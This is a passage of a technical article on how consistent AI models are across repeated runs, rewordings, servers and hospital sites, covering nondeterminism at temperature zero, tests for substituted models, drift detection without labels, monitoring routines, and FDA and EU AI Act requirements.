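| Model | Standard deviation over repeated runs | Largest difference between rewordings (most similar 80%) | Effect of swapping the options' order |
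|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 |

(The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its own numbers show the opposite.)

The figures for Claude Opus 5 also show why a test of rewording needs repeated runs for comparison. If the estimate for each of the 37 rewordings varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.312, the most similar 80% would span about 0.8 points even if the wording made no difference. The measured span was 0.860 points, only slightly more. The paper does not make clear whether 0.312 is the uncertainty of a whole estimate. If it describes single runs, the wording matters more. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time shifted the switching point by 1.459 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

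Three of the models were almost perfectly stable even at temperature 1.0, where each token is chosen with some randomness. This randomness has little effect when one answer is far more probable than the rest. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these models simply calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is phrased. In more realistic scenarios, models were less stable when the prompt left open which goal mattered, and more stable when it stated a fixed consequence, such as a bridge closing below a certain value. By analogy, a hospital template that spells out the reporting rule should produce steadier answers than one that asks for a general judgement, but this needs testing.

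Longer tasks are less stable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), 15 models worked as agents, which means that they carried out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allows users to set it. If a share $p$ of the runs on a task succeed, the task's consistency score is

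$$1 - 4p(1-p),$$

and the group averages these scores over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one with four successes in five scores 0.36. The scale does not quite start at zero, because an agent that succeeds half the time at random still averages 0.2 over five runs. Consistency was low for all models, including the latest, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.

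Rabanser and colleagues also tested models with renamed fields and different date formats, as might be found in two hospitals' record systems, and with reworded instructions. Most models lost little accuracy when the fields and formats changed, but the effect of rewording varied widely between models. The group measured both effects as the ratio of accuracy after the change to accuracy before it, so newly solved tasks could hide new failures.

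### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

The repeated agent runs differed even at temperature zero. The reason lies in how servers add numbers.

1. **Rounding makes sums depend on their order.** Many servers use a 16-bit format called BF16, which just above 1 can only represent steps of 0.0078. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the small numbers first, their sum is more than half a step and the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 to 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.
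2. **The order depends on the batch and the hardware.** A server processes requests from several users together. Its software splits long sums into blocks, and the split can change with the number of requests, the type of processor and the number of processors.
3. **A small difference can change the most probable token.** In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word.
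4. **The model continues from its own text.** Every later token depends on the one that changed, so the two answers can drift apart completely.

A pathology model's head has the same rounding errors, but it produces only one score, so a tiny error matters only for a case almost exactly at the threshold. A language model that reasons for thousands of tokens meets many near-ties between possible next tokens, and a tiny error at any of them can change which token it chooses.

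Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes variation in a model's outputs mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers used to blame processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual calculations contain almost no operations affected by that order. The same batch would give the same result, but a user cannot control who else sends a request at that moment. Fixing the random seed does not help, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens, not the rounding that comes before it (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

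Yuan and colleagues measured the effect at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much finer steps.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 |
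| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | Almost 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | Almost 0 |

Unlike the Qwen model, the DeepSeek model writes out long chains of reasoning. The figure of 9.15 on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On MATH500, the DeepSeek model's text differed between set-ups for over 90% of the problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32, yet its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point. Many of the differing texts must have led to the same final answer, although some changes from right to wrong may have cancelled changes from wrong to right.

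These models have 7 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues did not run large-scale tests on models with more than 70 billion. The mechanism also applies to larger models, but the percentages may differ.

### What identical output costs

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged.

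Batch-invariant software keeps the coarse numbers but always splits the sums in the same way, so other users' requests no longer affect the output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In 50 trials with varying batches, ordinary SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the batch-invariant version always gave the same one.

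With the feature turned on, processing took 34% longer on average with the two faster of three options, and between 24% and 55% longer across all the tests. A 34% increase means that the same server handles about a quarter fewer requests. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a 61.5% slowdown for its first version. These figures date from September 2025, when LMSYS recommended the feature mainly for debugging and aimed to bring the slowdown below 20%. The feature did not then support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and models spread over more than two processors needed further changes.

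The test varied the batch but kept the machine the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that different processors, drivers or software libraries can still change the rounding. Two hospitals running batch-invariant software on different hardware may therefore each get repeatable results that differ from the other's. To get identical text, they also need the same hardware, software and settings, or one shared server.

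Most hospitals need the same conclusion rather than the same text, and they can get closer to that more easily. Asking for a short answer from a fixed list gives the text fewer places to diverge. Taking a majority vote over several runs also helps when one answer is much more likely than the others. If a model gives one of two answers 90% of the time, two single runs agree 82% of the time, while two majority votes over five runs each agree 98% of the time but take five times as much computation. When both answers are equally likely, voting doesn't improve agreement, and the hospital should probably send such cases to a person.

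### How much disagreement is a site effect?

If two hospitals send the same prompts to their servers and 11% of the answers differ, the servers may still be equivalent, because each might disagree with itself almost as often. A fair comparison needs repeated runs at both sites:

1. Choose a few hundred typical cases, remove anything that identifies the patients, and store the exact text of each prompt, including the hidden instructions that the software adds.
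2. Record the model version, the number format of the weights, the software, the hardware and the sampling settings at each site.
3. Run every prompt about five times at each site. Spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, since the load affects the output, and alternate between the sites so that an update does not fall between two blocks of runs.
4. Reduce each output to its conclusion by the same rule at both sites.
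5. Calculate how often two runs agree within site A, within site B and between the two.

The site effect is the agreement lost by moving from one site to the other:

$$\text{site effect} = \frac{\text{A with A} + \text{B with B}}{2} - \text{A with B}$$

If repeated runs agree on 92% of prompts within each hospital and on 89% between the two hospitals, only the 3-point difference is evidence of a site effect. The other 8 points of disagreement would occur at a single hospital.

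The formula uses the average of the two sites' self-agreement rates because comparing against one site's rate alone can mislead. Suppose A agrees with itself on 92% of prompts, B with itself on 82%, and the two with each other on 87%. Agreement between the sites is 5 points below A's rate but equal to the average. The sites tend towards the same answers, but B's vary more between runs, so the remedy is to make B more repeatable rather than to correct its answers.

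A sizeable shift in answers can produce only a small site effect. For a yes-or-no question that A answers "yes" with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, the formula reduces to $(p-q)^2$. If A answers "yes" 60% of the time and B 50%, agreement falls by only 1 point. The hospitals should therefore also compare their shares of "yes" answers, which show the direction of the shift. Kappa and the other agreement statistics described earlier also apply here.

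The number of prompts limits precision much more than the number of runs. If the 3 points come from a few prompts on which the sites give opposite answers every time, 400 prompts with five runs per site give a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. With 100 prompts, the interval includes zero. The analyst has to resample whole prompts with all their runs, as with several scans of one slide.

To find the cause of a difference, the group can exchange templates. Compared with hospital A's usual setup, running A's template on B's server changes only the server, and running B's template on A's server changes only the input. If the two templates produce different outputs on a single server about as often as the hospitals' outputs differ in practice, a common template will help more than new hardware.

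### Is the other site running the same model?

A hospital that buys access to a model from a provider cannot inspect the model's weights. The provider may have compressed them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, or replaced the model with a newer version under the same name. Unlike the rounding differences between batches, either change affects every request, and averaging over more runs will not remove its effect.

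*Model Equality Testing* (2024) provides a statistical test of this suspicion. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects many outputs from each, and checks whether both sets could come from one distribution. The comparison works like the formula for the site effect, but with whole texts. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test compares pairs of outputs character by character or token by token to measure their similarity. If outputs are more similar within each set than between the sets, by more than chance would explain, the tester concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

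*DiFR* also describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one output per prompt from the suspect service. The tester ranks that output against about 100 outputs from the trusted copy, using the probabilities the copy assigns. If the models match, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. The test suits a hospital that pays for each request but can run the open weights itself.

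*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one, the outputs sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on two sets of difficult questions, one in mathematics and one in science. The test used a 5% significance level, so a single rejection of equality could easily be due to chance, but repeated rejections for one model are more convincing. A rejection does not show whether the reseller used another model, compressed the weights or added hidden instructions.

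*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing a comparison with a trusted copy of a model does not prove that a service is faithful to it, because the test covers only the prompts and the number of outputs that the tester chose. A model with compressed weights might match the original on common questions but differ on rare diagnoses, so a hospital should include its own difficult cases. If the hospital keeps the outputs, it can later compare the service's new outputs with them, which is the only option when the weights are secret.

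## Monitoring sites after deployment

A model that passed its acceptance test can still fail later, for example if the laboratory replaces a scanner, a supplier changes a dye, or the hospital starts to receive different patients. It can take months for a second biopsy or a relapse to show that a result was wrong. Until then, the hospital has only the images, their embeddings and the model's scores to check for errors.

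### What unlabelled cases can show

The usual drift test checks whether recent embeddings or scores could come from the same distribution as those stored from validation. With enough cases, it detects very small differences, including harmless ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) gave a model men's census records as examples and tested it on women's. Its accuracy in predicting income rose by 9 percentage points, yet 12 of 15 standard detectors raised an alarm on nearly every batch.

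Tests on inputs cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If pathologists adopt a new grading rule, for example, the slides look the same as before, but the correct labels for some of them change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that even someone with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs cannot work out the new accuracy without an assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs.

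Different assumptions can lead to different answers for the same batch. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on validation data, where half the cases are positive. It is 80% accurate there and labels 60% of cases positive, but at a new clinic it labels only 36% positive.

| Assumption | Implied prevalence | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity have not changed (label shift) | 10% | 72% |
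| A positive or negative result is as trustworthy as before (covariate shift) | 35% | 83% |

The unlabelled data can't be used to tell which row is correct. A hospital that knows its approximate prevalence can choose between the two rows, but both are wrong if the reporting rule has also changed.

### Tests that aim at harmful shift

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two newer methods that try to raise an alarm only when performance suffers. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors and track that estimate over time. The method from Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for extreme changes or concept shift. Garg and colleagues showed that inputs alone cannot identify a concept shift, so detecting one requires labels.

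Other methods, based on disagreement, try to change a model's predictions on new cases while keeping it correct on familiar ones. This is easier when the new cases are unlike the familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea to tabular foundation models in a test called CALD. These models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, take a table of labelled rows as examples and predict the labels of new rows in one pass, without training. The rows can be embeddings, so a tabular model can also serve as the head on an image encoder.

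CALD works as follows:

1. Set aside 128 labelled cases from the original data as an anchor.
2. Take a batch of 128 other original cases. For 50 small steps, train the model's last layers to classify the anchor correctly and to contradict the model's first predictions on the batch.
3. Record the remaining error on the anchor, then restore the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 50 batches to find the normal range of this error.
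5. Do the same with a new, unlabelled batch, and raise an alarm if the anchor error is below the 5th percentile of the normal range.

A low anchor error is the warning sign. If the batch resembles the anchor, contradicting the predictions on the batch also damages those on the anchor, so the anchor error stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model can contradict the predictions on it and still keep the anchor error low.

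The group tested CALD on 14 data sets. Seven were ordinary tables, such as hospital and bank records, and seven were embeddings of images or texts produced by other foundation models. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, the largest drop they expected from sampling noise. The table shows average alarm rates for the seven harmful and the seven harmless shifts.

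| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 95% | 55% |
| Distance between the two sets of embeddings | 94% | 83% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination of the four, but its lead over the plain probability score comes entirely from the census data. Without that data set, CALD with TabICL raises false alarms on 50% of harmless batches and the plain probability score on 48%.

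One of the harmful shifts was in Camelyon17, the tumour collection from several Dutch hospitals, where accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. CALD detected every shifted batch in this collection with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN. The group had chosen the training step size separately for each data set, using batches they knew were shifted, which a hospital could not do. With one fixed step size, CALD with TabPFN detected every shifted Camelyon17 batch, but detection got worse on some other data sets.

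With the fixed setting, CALD is also guaranteed to raise a false alarm on at most 7% of batches if nothing has changed, and the measured rates averaged 6.4% to 6.8%. The guarantee does not cover harmless shifts. To reduce alarms on those, Nguyen and colleagues tried raising an alarm only if the model's confidence had also dropped. With TabPFN and the fixed setting, CALD alone caught 80% of harmful batches and raised alarms on 50% of harmless ones. Adding the confidence requirement lowered these rates to 77% and 17%. Testing only for a confidence drop caught 97% and raised alarms on 24%, so a hospital mainly concerned about missing failures would do better with that test. However, the test needs a model whose confidence falls when it makes mistakes, and confidence stayed high in the blood-cell heads that Sharma and Tapadiva tested.

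A final experiment confirms CALD's limit in detecting concept shift. The group swapped the correct labels between classes and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of ten data sets CALD was no better at telling these batches from normal ones than when nothing had changed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm does not measure how accurate the model still is. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but this works only if the model is well calibrated. For the blood-cell heads on outside data, this estimate would probably have been about 35 points too high.

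Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy at a new site without needing calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on labelled validation data. The developer finds the confidence threshold that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.72. If 78% of the cases at a new hospital exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate at the new site, so it overestimates accuracy when a new scanner makes the model confidently wrong.

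Accuracy is also a poor measure to estimate when a disease is rare, since a model that misses every case can be 98% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adjusting the model's confidence separately for each class, which makes it possible to estimate sensitivity, precision and AUC as well. The paper reports 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. The adjustments are still fitted on labelled data from the original site, so the method still assumes that they hold at the new one.

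Agreement between models offers a different kind of evidence. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many networks on familiar and shifted data. On several collections, the accuracies formed a straight line after a standard transformation, so that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{home}}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In those collections, the rate at which two networks agreed followed almost the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ from pairs of models and then convert home accuracy into accuracy at the new site. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, a model that is 95% accurate at home should be about 85% accurate at the new site.

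A developer can check whether the method is reliable by seeing whether the agreement rates form a line. Where they did, the estimates were within 2 percentage points on average. On Camelyon17, a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. The method therefore fails on the collection that most resembles the use of a pathology model at a new hospital, though a developer could detect the problem from the check.

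Foundation models add a complication, because heads trained on one frozen encoder tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the method works reliably only if each head starts from different random weights. Shuffling the training data or using different subsets was not enough. For heads on CLIP tested on distorted photographs, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random starts and by 36% to 37% with the alternatives. (Fully trained logistic heads all end up the same, so they would have to stop training earlier.)

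With suitable heads, agreement usually gave better estimates than ATC, but not always. Its error was 7% on satellite images, compared with 12% for ATC, but 8% on a newer set of ImageNet photographs, compared with 3% for ATC. This comparison leaves out Camelyon17 and other collections where the agreement rates did not form a clear line. Agreement was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

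Shared mistakes are the main danger in all agreement methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under a shift while the predictions are consistently wrong, and proposes a broadly trained foundation model as an additional reference.

Choosing between models is easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranks six models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from a new hospital. The method splits the unlabelled images into groups by predicted probability and estimates how cleanly each group separates the two classes. When each model had a small trained head, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking, meaning one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order.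 Ranking the models by their AUC at the original hospital gave correlations of 0.829 to 1.000, and the new method was mainly better when few labelled cases were available from the original hospital. The study covers one disease and one new hospital, and even the top-ranked model could be too inaccurate to use.

### A monitoring routine

None of these methods can replace labels or repeat recordings. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* also notes that the newer detectors do not specify how an organisation should respond to an alarm. A workable routine combines three kinds of data with rules that the hospital writes in advance. The numbers below are examples.

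The first kind of monitoring uses a fixed reference set of about 50 glass slides, including several with scores near the threshold. The laboratory rescans them every month and after every change of scanner or software, and compares the new scores with the stored ones. If the score differences between two scans typically vary by 0.3 logits, 50 slides are enough to detect an average shift of about 0.1 logits.

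The laboratory also needs stored tissue blocks to detect changes in staining, so that it can cut and stain fresh sections whenever it changes a dye or protocol. Slides fade with age, so it should replace a few at a time and scan the old and new ones together. A set of stored prompts serves the same purpose for a language model, where any update to the model or server counts as a change.

A hospital can monitor the distribution of the model's scores, which software can record for every site and scanner without extra work. The share of positive results, the average logit and the share of unreadable images are enough to start with. The hospital should compare these with the values from validation as well as last month's, because a slow drift can stay within the monthly limits for years.

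The third check is a small random sample of cases that an expert labels each month without seeing the model's output. Only this sample can reveal a concept shift. With 50 cases a month and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is 8 percentage points for one month and about 3 for six months combined. If positive cases are rare, the hospital can label extra cases that the model classified as positive, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it calculates accuracy. Cases that doctors question are worth reviewing, but they are not a random sample and make the model look worse than it is.

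Alarm limits have to allow for the number of checks. A group that checks ten sites every month makes 120 checks a year. It should expect five or six false alarms a year with a limit of two standard errors, and about one every three years with a limit of three. Rescanning 50 slides takes little effort, so two standard errors is a reasonable trigger for rescanning, and three is a reasonable trigger for interrupting use.

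| Reference set | Labelled sample | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shifted, same order | Any result | Scanner, stain or software | Revert the change, or recalibrate and repeat the acceptance test |
| Order of scores changed | Any result | Scanner, stain or software | Revert the change, or stop using the model there |
| Stable | As accurate as before | Different patients | Continue, and update the prevalence used for probabilities |
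| Stable | Less accurate | New kinds of case or a new reporting rule | Stop for the affected cases and find out which labels changed |

A hospital can revert only if it has kept the old software and model version. The rules should also name a person who can switch the model off without waiting for a meeting.

### Working through an alarm

Suppose a model normally gives 12% positive results at a site. In the latest batch of 200 cases it gives 36, or 18%. The standard error of the share is

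$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} = 0.023,$$

so the batch is 0.06/0.023, or about 2.6 standard errors, too high. Chance alone would produce a share this high in slightly less than 1% of batches. For the group with 120 checks a year, that is about once a year, so the result justifies a closer look but not yet an interruption.

A change in either the scanner or the patients could have produced the 12 extra positive results in the batch, so the laboratory rescans the reference set to find out which. If its scores have risen by 0.4 logits on average, the patients cannot be the reason, because the slides are the same as before. The laboratory looks for a recent change, finds a scanner update, reverses it and checks that the reference scores return to normal. It then rescans the 200 cases, because some patients may already have received a wrong result.

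If the reference scores have not moved, the scanner and the software are not responsible. Freshly stained control sections can rule out the stain. The remaining explanation is a change in the patients, for example because a clinic that sees more suspected cancers has started to send its samples. In that case, the 18% may be correct. Raising the threshold to return the positive rate to 12% would turn 12 positive results negative, and each could be a missed cancer. Labelling a random sample of the batch shows whether the model is still accurate on the new patients.

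### What regulators ask

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise specific changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The description should state whether a change will apply to all devices or only to some, such as those at one hospital. A manufacturer could therefore include site-specific recalibration in its plan, with the acceptance test as part of the protocol.

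The FDA's documents on real-world performance are less settled. A January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices encourages manufacturers to describe how they will monitor performance after release. In September 2025 the agency requested public comment on how to measure real-world performance, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties. Manufacturers should check for newer FDA documents on both topics before they submit a plan.

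Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, and those that keep learning after release must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into their training. The article sets no numerical limits and does not mention agreement between sites, so providers have to choose and justify their own limits. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after release.

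These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the regulated products include medical devices that need an outside assessment.
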